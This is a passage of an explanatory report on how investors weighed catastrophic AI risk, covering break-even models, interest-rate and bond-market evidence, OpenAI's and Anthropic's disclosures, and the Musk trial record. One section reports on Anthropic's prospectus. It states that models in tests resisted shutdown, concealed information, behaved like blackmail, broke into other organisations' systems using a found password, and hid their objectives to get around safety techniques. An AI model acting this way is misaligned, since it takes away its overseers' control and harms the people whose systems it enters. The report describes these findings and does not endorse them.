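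When γ is 2 or 3, wellbeing has a ceiling, so even unlimited consumption would justify only slightly more risk than 10% growth would. Longer lives would justify far more risk. In the model, halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. People who might die of cancer anyway can reasonably accept some risk of dying from AI in exchange for a cure.

A company that counts every dollar equally behaves as if γ were zero. In Jones's formula, a person with that attitude would value a year of life at only one year's consumption and would accept a 10% chance of extinction every year in return for 10% growth. This is much closer to the investor's arithmetic than to the preferences economists usually assume people have.

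The model probably makes extinction look more acceptable than many people would find it. It treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse. It also leaves out spending to make AI safer. Jones added this spending in his 2025 work and found that at least 1% of GDP a year was justified in most of the scenarios he tried, even with no weight on future generations. The results in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) were also "extremely sensitive" to risk aversion, and the paper likewise concluded that society spends too little on AI safety.

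### Investors would die too

One objection to the investor's arithmetic is that extinction would kill investors and their families, and no return would compensate them for that. Jones's model strengthens the objection, because the rich have the most to lose and the least to gain from more consumption. If γ is 2, his formula implies that someone with average American consumption would accept an extinction risk of up to about 1.7% a year in return for 10% growth. Someone who consumes ten times as much would accept only about 0.14%.

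If wealthy executives think this way, their decision to invest is some evidence of what they believed. They may have thought the danger was very small, or that it would be the same whatever they did. They may also have hoped that AI would cure diseases that would otherwise kill them, which in the model justifies accepting a great deal of risk.

The argument works less well for catastrophes that most people survive. One that killed ten million people would kill about one person in 800, and a wealthy investor might expect to be safer than average. Even for extinction, investors who think only of themselves count their own lives, not the other eight billion. If 100 decision-makers each valued their life at $1 billion, their combined loss would be $100 billion, less than a hundred-thousandth of the $80,000 trillion in the table above.

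### If one funder refuses, another may step in

A funder may also argue that refusing to invest wouldn't change the chance of catastrophe, because someone else would put up the same money.

This changes the arithmetic for extinction in a surprising way. The break-even formula compares an investment that might become worthless with cash that keeps its value. But cash is worthless after an extinction too. A funder who expects the same risk either way should therefore multiply both sides by the chance of survival:

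(1 − p)qV > (1 − p)I

The (1 − p) factor cancels, so investing pays whenever qV is greater than I. A funder who is sure of being replaced therefore has the same financial reason to invest whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 90%.

Microsoft can't easily use this argument for its early investments. Nadella testified that Microsoft had supported a young laboratory that nobody else would fund, GeekWire reported. If so, refusing to invest in 2019 might have slowed OpenAI considerably. By 2026 the argument was much more plausible, because OpenAI could raise $122 billion in one round and Anthropic could sell a record amount of shares to the public.

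Replacement is rarely perfect, however. A developer may need months to find another funder, which may offer less money or ask for different terms. Suppose a funder's money would raise the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by one in 1,000, and that nine times out of ten another funder would supply the same money. The first funder's decision to invest still raises the chance by one in 10,000, an expected harm of $10 billion. If every funder invests because the others would, together they produce a result that none could have produced alone. They could avoid this only if they all agreed to hold back or a government set limits for all of them.

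### Owners who hold a bit of everything

Pension funds and index funds own small stakes in thousands of companies. A catastrophe caused by one company would damage the others, so such a fund would bear some of the harm as losses on its other holdings, even though limited liability protects it from lawsuits.

Suppose a pension fund owns 1% of every listed company, including Microsoft. If Microsoft's $13 billion investment grows to $92 billion, the fund's share of the profit is $790 million. If a catastrophe instead reduces the value of other companies by $20 trillion, the fund loses $200 billion. With q = 1, the fund's break-even chance of catastrophe is about 0.4%, compared with 86% for Microsoft on its own.

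The fund would also gain if AI made other companies more profitable. If success added $2 trillion to those companies' value, the threshold would rise to about 9%. A diversified owner should therefore care about catastrophe much more than a single company does, but it may also want AI to advance quickly.

A portfolio's value is a poor measure of human harm, though, because the deaths of people who own little and buy little barely affect share prices. Also, Microsoft's directors, not the fund's managers, decide what Microsoft invests in, and they usually judge success by how Microsoft performs.

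### What interest rates should show

If investors as a group took AI catastrophe seriously, some market price might reveal it. Economists have looked mainly at real interest rates, which are interest rates after subtracting expected inflation. A standard formula links them to the future that savers expect:

r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ (rho) is people's impatience to spend now, δ (delta) is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and γ (gamma) is risk aversion, as in Jones's model. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save today, and people who expect to die by then have even less. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates.

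Suppose ρ is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 1% a year and there is no risk of extinction. The real interest rate is then 2%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. If growth stayed at 1% but people came to expect a 1% chance of extinction each year, the rate would rise only to 3%.

Hopes and fears about AI both raise interest rates, so we could not tell from a high rate which of them investors felt. The two effects also differ greatly in size. A 25% chance of extinction spread evenly over 30 years is slightly less than 1% a year, and would raise the interest rate by about one percentage point. Central-bank policy and government borrowing can easily move rates by that much. A 20% chance within five years would add more than four points, which would be easier to see.

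Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first used this reasoning to test beliefs about AI in a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were badly wrong. They defined transformative AI as technology that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

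The test relies on interest rates following expectations. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) checked this using inflation-linked bonds (which pay a fixed return on top of inflation) from 14 countries and professional forecasts of growth and inflation in 89 countries. When forecasters expected growth to be one percentage point higher, real interest rates were about 0.6 points higher on the inflation-linked bonds and about 0.2 points higher in the larger set of countries. But growth expectations explained at most about a quarter of the variation in rates, and usually much less. At the end of 2022, the ten-year real rate in the United States was 1.6%. From that rate, their simplest estimate of growth over the next decade was 2.6% a year, far below the 30% they associated with transformative AI, though they warned against taking the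 number literally.

The evidence on extinction is weaker, because nobody can compare countries that faced it with countries that did not. Chow and colleagues relied partly on studies of individuals. In one, people in Malawi saved more when a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. In another, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. For whole populations, Chow and colleagues found only tentative correlations between saving and fear of nuclear war.

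By March 2026, interest rates still did not reflect Silicon Valley's expectations of rapid growth. Halperin discussed the reasons in an interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Bond investors may not share those expectations, or the standard formula may be too simple, since people save more when the future is uncertain, which lowers interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept that if AI brings new goods that people badly want, extra income could stay valuable and growth might not raise rates, though extinction risk still would.

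In later models, AI raises interest rates much less, or lowers them. Wachter and Wachter calculated that technology companies' spending on AI implies expected growth of about 7% a year, with a large risk attached, but the interest rate on safe loans rises by only half a percentage point in their model. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reported a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In his model, AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets, and everyone else wants safe savings. Low interest rates therefore don't prove that investors dismiss transformative AI.

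### How bond markets react to new models

Interest rates depend on many things besides AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tried to isolate AI's effect by looking at what happened to US government bonds around 30 release dates of major new models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025.

Bond yields, the interest that buyers earn at the current price, fell around these releases. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. They began falling 10 to 15 trading days before a release, perhaps because some outside experts had already tried the model.

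To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates. After adjusting for the number of bonds tested, they found that changes as large as those within 15 trading days of the real releases would occur by chance about 4% of the time. With a window of 30 trading days, the figure was 13%, which researchers would not normally find convincing.

Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. After 17 releases, forecasters expected general AI sooner, and after 13 they expected it later. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 that suggested faster progress. Falls that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time over the shorter window and 4% of the time over the longer one. The result held when the researchers removed any single release, but removing some combinations of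 two or three made it statistically insignificant.

The standard formula predicts that yields will rise, not fall, if investors come to expect either faster growth or a higher risk of extinction. In a simple model, Andrews and Farboodi calculated that the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters) by 0.098 percentage points. Over 30 releases, that chance would fall by nearly three percentage points, so investors would have to have started out believing it was at least 3%. Andrews and Farboodi found these numbers surprisingly large and looked for other explanations.

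They also found direct evidence that extinction risk was not the only cause. An ordinary government bond and an inflation-protected one that pay out on the same date would both be worthless after human extinction, so a change in the probability of extinction can't alter the price of one relative to the other. But the relative price did change for longer-term bonds.

Other economists have suggested that good news about AI enriches wealthy people, who put much of the gain into safe bonds. Kung, Lustig and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026) that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this, because the price of insurance against a US government default did not move much. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren found that bond yields fell around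 releases of closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download.

The study is good evidence that bond investors see AI as important for the whole economy, but not that they fear a catastrophe. The simplest reading of its results is that new models made them less afraid of one.

### AI shares as insurance

Share prices are even harder to interpret than interest rates. Successful AI might raise profits, but it would also raise the interest rate investors use to value future profits, which lowers share prices. Extinction would make all shares worthless. Chow and colleagues add that governments might take over a company with transformative AI, or that the winning developer might not be listed on a stock market.

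High prices for AI shares could even reflect fear of AI. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Andrew Chen (2026) models an "AI singularity", a sudden leap in AI that makes the economy 50% larger but halves the share of it that ordinary households receive, leaving them 25% poorer. AI companies do well in the same event, so households buy AI shares to insure against their loss of income. They can't insure themselves fully, because founders and early investors hold much of the ownership privately.

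Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the specification, and AI agents produced most of the paper. With a 1% yearly chance of a singularity and no risk of extinction, AI shares in the model cost 26.5 times their annual dividends, and other shares cost 13.3 times theirs. If a fifth of singularities led to extinction, the figures would be 20.5 and 12.0. AI shares insure investors against being left poor by a singularity, and that insurance is less valuable if the singularity might also kill them.

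In this model, fear of losing a job raises the price of AI shares and fear of extinction lowers it. An investor who paid $83 for an Anthropic share might have been optimistic about AI, worried about being replaced by it, or both. Chen compares the model's results with the Nasdaq index, which is full of technology companies and has risen about 50% more than the broader S&P 500 since 2015. The comparison is loose because technology companies' profits have grown too, and the S&P 500 also contains many AI companies.

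### Why prices may miss extinction

Suppose a trader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2040, while everyone else thinks the chance is zero. The trader would not be alive to collect on a contract that pays $1 million after extinction. Swapping shares for government bonds wouldn't help either, because both would be worthless. For the same reason, p dropped out of the calculation for the funder who expected to be replaced. Extinction risk gives people a reason to spend more and save less, but no reason to prefer one investment over another.

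The trader could borrow money and spend it before the catastrophe. Borrowing $100,000 for 30 years at a real interest rate of 2% would mean repaying about $181,000 in today's money if the world survives. Lenders limit how much people can borrow this way, and few people want to risk being poor in old age because of a forecast. In most markets, people who forecast well make money, which gives their opinions more influence on prices, but a trader who correctly forecast a catastrophe would have no profits to bet with afterwards.

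A trader who expects a catastrophe that kills everyone has one way to profit beforehand, which is to bet that interest rates will rise as other investors become frightened. The bet pays only if this happens early enough for the trader to spend the money. If other investors stay calm until the catastrophe, the trader loses money on the bet for years.

Survivors of a smaller catastrophe could collect on their bets, so prices should reflect that risk better than the risk of extinction. For example, someone who expected AI to help cause an epidemic could bet against airlines. But fear of a disaster that most people survive tends to lower interest rates, because people want safe savings to get through it, while fear of extinction raises them. If investors fear both, the two effects could partly cancel out.

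Bond prices also combine the views of everyone who trades bonds. The boards of Microsoft, Amazon and Google could have thought catastrophe likely or absurd without noticeably affecting those prices, so evidence of their beliefs has to come from their own words and decisions.

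## What funders were told about catastrophic risk

### OpenAI's "donation" notice

Until its reorganisation in October 2025, OpenAI took outside investment through OpenAI Global, LLC. In that company's operating agreement, the contract between it and its owners, OpenAI told investors that they could lose all their money and that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". It added that it might be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

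OpenAI also told investors that its duty to its mission, safe AGI that benefits all of humanity, came before any obligation to make a profit. It said that it might never make a profit, and that it could spend all its cash on research without owing investors anything.

The notice is good evidence that funders knew OpenAI might sacrifice their returns, but not that they knew about catastrophic risk, because its explicit warnings all concern investors' money. The remark about a post-AGI world could equally describe a world so rich that money hardly matters or one in ruins. The word "safe" implies that AGI could be unsafe, but OpenAI did not say in the notice what would happen if it were, how likely that was or who might be hurt.

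Investors could have learned more from OpenAI's charter, a 2018 statement of principles that the notice referred to. In the charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity, and worried that the last stages of AGI development could become a race with no time for adequate safety precautions. In a 2015 blog post, Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Both documents were public when Microsoft first invested in 2019.

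### Public warnings and estimates

Anthropic wrote in March 2023, about six months before Amazon's first investment, that "the consequences could be dire" if a system much more competent than human experts pursued goals that conflicted with people's interests. It thought rapid changes to jobs, economies and the balance of power between countries could also be catastrophic. It acknowledged that one or both of these worries might turn out to be wrong.

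In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to take the risk of human extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed it. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) mentioned Amodei's signature when Anthropic listed.

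Some signatories worked for funders, including Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google. They signed as individuals, and the sentence they signed gives no probability, date or mechanism. But after May 2023 neither Microsoft nor Google could plausibly claim not to have been told about the risk. Microsoft had committed its $10 billion to OpenAI four months earlier, and it invested again in October 2024.

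Several people inside the developers have also put numbers on the danger:

| Who | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10% to 25% | Something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | About 10% to 20% | AI ending humanity |
| Evan Hubinger, safety researcher at Anthropic | More than 10% | AI killing humanity within ten years |

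The estimates do not all measure the same thing. Nolan described Amodei's figure as the chance that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei, who gave it in a 2023 podcast interview, was talking about a civilisation-wide catastrophe, which some people might survive. Musk gave his figure at a conference in March 2024, agreeing with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reported Hubinger's estimate, the only one of the three with a deadline.

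All three are personal judgements, so a funder could reasonably have disagreed with them, though it could less easily have missed them. Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was "deeply unclear" whether its institutions were mature enough to use it. Three months later, Amazon invested another $5 billion in Anthropic and Google committed up to $40 billion.

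### OpenAI's risk document for investors

American companies can sell shares privately to institutions and wealthy people without publishing a prospectus. The law still forbids them to mislead those buyers, so they often provide a written list of risks. OpenAI provided one in early 2026, during the financing round that eventually reached $122 billion.

CNBC saw the document and reported in March 2026 that it contained a long section of risk factors. OpenAI warned that it depended on Microsoft for "a substantial portion of our financing and compute". It had committed to spend about $665 billion on computing by 2030 and was fighting three lawsuits from Musk or xAI. It thought its unusual structure, with a charity in control, could also be a risk. The Standard's *OpenAI warns Microsoft ties pose risk ahead of potential IPO CNBC reports* says that OpenAI, when asked about the passage on Microsoft,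 called it a standard legal risk factor.

CNBC did not mention any warning about extinction or loss of human control. Its story concentrated on Microsoft, so the document may contain one, but a warning like Anthropic's would have been an obvious thing to report. The closest CNBC's account comes to public harm is at least 14 lawsuits in which ChatGPT users or their families blame the product for "mental illness leading to suicide, death or other injury". OpenAI told investors that it was reviewing the cases in light of its existing safeguards.

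OpenAI also warned that a regional conflict affecting the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could cause "severe disruptions" to its supply chain. A war over Taiwan could kill a great many people, but OpenAI warned investors about it because it could leave the company short of chips.

### Anthropic's prospectus

News outlets reported on Anthropic's warnings before it published its prospectus. In early September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned. Fortune (2026) reported that he accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety. In *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), Semafor asked how Anthropic's lawyers would word a risk factor that meant "we might cause the end of civilization". On 29 September, almost a month before the filing became public, The Straits Times reported that Anthropic planned to warn investors of "catastrophic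 or existential risks to humanity".

The risk factors in Anthropic's October filing run to about 69,800 words. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compared this with other technology companies' filings and found that the next longest section, from the quantum computing company Quantinuum, had 50,400 words, while Meta's had 15,600. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's. Much of the section concerns matters unrelated to catastrophe, including Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, local opposition to data centres and the danger of losing key staff.

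The most quoted sentence is more cautious than the headlines about it. Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that "sufficiently advanced AI systems" could pose catastrophic or existential risks if developers built and ran them without appropriate safeguards, especially if someone misused them as weapons or let them act with little supervision. Direct Message News pointed out that Anthropic did not write that its own AI would end humanity. The sentence includes no probability, and it would be true even if Anthropic's managers thought the concerns were baseless.

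Anthropic was more direct about its existing models, telling investors that in tests they had tried to resist shutdown, concealed information and behaved in ways "resembling blackmail". It also said its most capable models could give "meaningful assistance" to someone trying to make chemical or biological weapons. Mills reported that four models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and opened somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

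Several of the warnings concern Anthropic's ability to detect problems with its models. The models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. A model with the wrong goals could therefore damage the work meant to detect it, or influence the training of later models. Nolan reported that the models had also become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by hiding their objectives. Anthropic expected that its ability to measure how well the models follow human intentions "may decline as a result". The models might also work too fast for human reviewers to keep up.

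Anthropic also admitted that its models' abilities could "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safeguards. It warned that, now that AI contributes to its research, progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". It told investors that its success depends largely on having the best models. An investor who read these passages would have learned that Anthropic's commercial success depends on the same progress that could outpace its safeguards.

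Anthropic told investors that if safeguards fell behind, it could face safety incidents, new regulation and a damaged reputation. It also said an accident at a competitor could hurt the company, because the public might turn against the whole industry.

### What a risk factor proves

Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, explained in a commentary on Anthropic's filing that the prospectus developed in response to the investment manias of the railway age. Its purpose was to tell investors what could go wrong for them. In the United States, the Securities Act of 1933 requires a company that sells shares to the public to file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and SEC rules require the prospectus to discuss the main risks of the investment.

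The SEC does not vouch for the accuracy of a prospectus, and the cover of Anthropic's filing carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". If a prospectus omits an important fact or gets one wrong, buyers can sue the company, its directors and the banks that handled the sale for the money they lost when the shares fell. Buyers who already knew the missing fact cannot recover their losses, so each warning gives the company a defence.

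Companies are eager to list dangers because shareholders may sue over a risk that was left out, but hardly anyone sues over one that was included and never happened. We can therefore infer from a risk factor that the company's lawyers thought the danger worth mentioning, but not that managers thought it likely. Lawyers might mention a danger that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening.

The State of AI, a newsletter, argues that the prospectus is nevertheless stronger evidence than Anthropic's earlier warnings. Talking about existential risk had done the company little harm, and had even helped by setting it apart from competitors. In a prospectus, managers can be held liable for how they describe risks. The argument is most convincing for the factual claims. American courts have let investors sue companies that described a danger as hypothetical after it had happened, so Anthropic had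 a strong legal reason to report its models' break-ins accurately. The same legal pressure applies much less to a sentence about concerns that other people have raised.

Publishing a prospectus also doesn't prove that anyone read it. At 250 words a minute, the risk factors alone would take more than four and a half hours to read. Anthropic published them on 26 October and its shares began trading on 19 November, so buyers had 24 days. Many individual investors probably never opened the document. But Google, Nvidia and five other companies together bought $26 billion of shares in the private sale, and companies that spend such sums employ lawyers to read the documents. We can be confident that someone at each of the seven knew about the warning, but not that its directors discussed it or thought it was true.

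Securities law also does not protect people who do not own shares. If an AI catastrophe hurt them, they could not sue under the prospectus rules, however misleading the prospectus was. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who wrote to Amodei after the filing, was worried about ordinary savers. Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns AI Giant* (2026) reports that she argued Anthropic's risks "demand greater scrutiny before they become intertwined with the public capital markets" and warned that the offering could leave Americans "holding the bag". American law mostly leaves that scrutiny to buyers, and lets a company sell shares in a very dangerous business as long as it describes the dangers.

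### How candid was Anthropic?

Mills called Anthropic's IPO filing "an unusually candid warning" about a technology that may become harder to control. An expert quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* agreed that "this is not an ordinary technology risk". Other developers may copy the filing's wording, which Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* treated as a precedent.

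Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had played the danger down. He objected that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice ("concerns have been raised"), which leaves unclear who is giving the warning. He also complained that Anthropic mostly treats misaligned models as an ordinary engineering problem. He thought the company wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible.

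His criticism of the central sentence is fair, since investors would have learned more from Amodei's own estimate. It is less convincing when applied to the whole filing, because few companies tell investors that their product has broken into strangers' computers or that they may be losing the ability to measure whether it is safe.

Another complaint is that investors heard the same development described as both a danger and a selling point. Mowshowitz described Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and noted that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. The physicist and campaigner Max Tegmark accused AI developers of publicly warning that self-improving systems could cause extinction while privately boasting to investors about their "competitive advantage". Some investors thought the attention was useful publicity before a share sale,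 according to Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026).

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) agreed that the filing covers catastrophe, rogue AI agents and lost jobs, but objected that it treats them only as possible harms to Anthropic, with no separate account of the harm AI might do to everyone else. Anthropic even lists its openness about risk as a risk, warning that its public statements "may be used against us in litigation".

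Chakravorti and the charity Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks, drawn from investigations, court cases and other records. Its entries include people in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud, doctors in Poland who lost skills after relying on AI, and Kenyan workers who had to label disturbing material. He found that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and does not mention the loss of human skills. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement". He argues that this would suit a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law already requires to report periodically on how it has served the people it affects.

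These examples are serious harms but far from catastrophic, and the Dutch case did not involve Anthropic. The proposal matters more for consent than for disclosure. A prospectus lets investors refuse the risk by not buying, whereas a public statement would tell other people what they face without giving them a way to refuse it.

### What funders told their own shareholders

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia are public companies whose shareholders have indirectly funded OpenAI, Anthropic or both. Each company must discuss its main risks in an annual report to shareholders. A funder that took the developers' warnings seriously might have passed some of them on.

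In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined which AI risks the world's largest companies publicly acknowledge. They studied the 100 most valuable listed companies as of 15 December 2025 and another 100 chosen at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They gathered 539 documents, including an annual report from every company and other documents on AI risks or governance. They emailed the companies to ask for corrections and missing documents, but only 16 replied. A language model sorted the relevant passages into 24 kinds of AI risk, and human reviewers checked every company's result for every risk.

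Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risks. Saeri and colleagues estimated that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, plus or minus about eight percentage points. Most companies that discussed AI risks chose familiar ones. Five risks made up more than half of acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud and scams, loss of privacy, and the devaluing of human creativity.

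The researchers compared these results with the opinions of 272 experts on AI risk. The experts expected some of the worst harms between 2025 and 2030 to come from AI systems with dangerous abilities, from developers and governments racing at the expense of safety, and from power concentrating among those who control advanced AI. Almost no company mentioned any of the three. If nothing changed, the experts thought that 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. However, their broad definition of catastrophe included a financial loss of $100 billion, which is less than the value of Amazon's shares in Anthropic at the offering price.

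Companies that develop general-purpose AI themselves also said little about the more extreme dangers. Of these, 85% acknowledged that AI could discriminate, but only 15% acknowledged that it could be misaligned, meaning that it might pursue goals that conflict with people's. The 200 companies cannot include many such developers, so one or two more could have changed those percentages noticeably. The sample also left out OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was publicly listed at the time.

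Saeri and colleagues warn that a company that doesn't mention a risk may still know about it and be managing it, while one that does mention a risk may do nothing about it. They still think disclosure is worth requiring, and give the example of British listed companies, which cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government made them report them.

The large funders' annual reports fit this pattern, and none of the passages described here concerned a catastrophe. In its report for the year to June 2018, the last before it invested in OpenAI, Microsoft warned that AI algorithms could be flawed and their data biased, and that this could harm its reputation or make it liable. Alphabet warned in its 2018 report that AI products could raise ethical, technological and legal problems that might damage its brands. Nvidia has since told shareholders that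 concerns about the responsible use of AI could hurt its reputation and finances. In its report for 2023, Amazon listed AI among the parts of its business subject to government regulation.

Microsoft's omission is the most striking, because two of its senior executives had signed the extinction statement. In its next annual report, for the year to June 2023, Microsoft warned that poor AI practices, its own or other companies', could harm individuals or society, but it placed the warning under reputation, competition and liability and did not mention extinction. CNBC noted that Microsoft added OpenAI to its list of competitors in its 2024 report.

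## What funders believed, and how they justify investing

### Microsoft's emails and testimony

A company may leave a danger out of its annual report and still believe the danger is real. The best evidence of what a funder privately believed comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years as a charity. He accused its leaders of abandoning their mission to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, and Microsoft of helping them. The case made public years of Microsoft's emails, board papers and text messages, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified.

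In the early documents, Microsoft's executives mainly wanted OpenAI as a customer. When OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015 and named Amazon's cloud business as a donor, Nadella asked his team, "Did we get called to participate?" In August 2016, a Microsoft slide deck recommended winning OpenAI as an Azure customer, partly because the publicity would attract developers and start-ups. GeekWire found both in a collection of more than 200 documents.

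The executives also doubted that OpenAI was close to building AGI. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, told colleagues around January 2018 that he had visited a year earlier and seen no immediate breakthrough. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical" of one, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. Eric Horvitz, the chief scientist, suspected that OpenAI was training AI to win the video game Dota 2 because Musk wanted to show people why they should worry about AI. Horvitz's remark comes closer to discussing catastrophe than anything else GeekWire quoted, but he was guessing at Musk's motives rather than giving his own opinion of the danger.

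By June 2019 Scott was "very, very worried" about Google, which was well ahead of Microsoft at training models. That month he and Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, asked the board to approve the first $1 billion for OpenAI. Scott wrote in the memo that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results, and that building its own programme without OpenAI would be "time-consuming and risky", GeekWire reported. He testified that Microsoft first had to do a substantial amount of checking on technical, financial, legal and governance matters. Those checks could have included safety, but GeekWire did not report that they did.

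In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion, Nadella wrote in an email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM built a popular personal computer in the 1980s but left the operating system to Microsoft, then a small supplier, which went on to dominate the industry. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* concluded that he was writing about survival, not AI safety. That describes the email fairly, but one message about competition can't show what else he believed. In January 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the board the memo that projected a $92 billion return, large enough that even a 10% chance of catastrophe would hardly have changed the deal's finances.

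Nadella often spoke of risk at the trial, and he meant the risk of losing money. He had in mind Microsoft's cash, the scarce computing power it had diverted from its own AI teams, and its dependence on a start-up. He testified that the investments "worked out well because we took the risk", Bloomberg Law reported, and that Microsoft had taken on "all the risk" after Musk left, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. When Musk's lawyer remarked on the $92 billion, Nadella told him to write "zero" or "negative" as well, Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. He also said the funding had been commercial from the beginning, according to Quartz, so Microsoft had not taken OpenAI's advice to think of an investment as a donation. Microsoft may well have borne most of the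 financial risk, but the risk of a catastrophe fell mainly on people who had no stake in either company.

Catastrophe does come up elsewhere in the trial record. In February 2023, weeks after Microsoft committed its $10 billion, Musk texted Altman that "the fate of civilization is at stake", and Altman replied, "i agree with that" (Internal Tech Emails, 2026, *The fate of civilization is at stake*). Altman had a reason to agree, because he was trying to placate a former backer who kept attacking his company, and the exchange is not evidence of what Microsoft believed.

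None of the Microsoft documents that these reporters described contains an assessment of the chance that AI could cause a catastrophe. Musk's lawyers selected the exhibits that GeekWire read, and they would have found it very useful to have a memo in which Microsoft's directors discussed human extinction and then invested anyway, while Microsoft could have used one showing that the directors had examined the danger carefully. If neither side produced such a memo, the board probably never discussed the subject at length. But the case concerned a charity's money, and executives may have dealt with safety elsewhere. For example, Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board whose job was to approve the release of OpenAI's most capable models.

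After OpenAI's board fired and reinstated Altman in November 2023, Nadella suggested new directors, most of them business leaders. In his one direct answer about safety, he testified, "I didn't think the challenge was safety."

On this evidence, Microsoft probably did not knowingly accept a catastrophic risk in 2019. Its executives had doubted a year earlier that AGI was near, and nothing suggests they had since come to fear it. The later investments are harder to judge. Two senior executives, Scott and Horvitz, signed the statement on extinction in May 2023. The next month, Nadella, the chief executive, told *Wired* that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast", because he expected it to bring abundance to eight billion people. By the time Microsoft invested again in October 2024, its leaders had publicly disagreed about the risk.

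### Investors who don't raise the subject

In September 2026, soon after people inside Anthropic said that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity, Axios asked analysts and investors whether they cared. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the credit-rating agency S&P, answered "No" and said that whether a company might end civilisation "isn't necessarily a question that comes up in our meetings". Mandeep Singh, who leads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, said the focus was on revenue because the developers had grown so fast.

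An analyst who hears warnings that AI is dangerous might raise the revenue forecast. If AI is powerful enough to threaten everyone, companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves, even if they would rather save the money. This argument is plausible for cyberattacks, because the models that find weaknesses in software can also help to fix them. The threat of extinction could also increase sales, but only until extinction happened.

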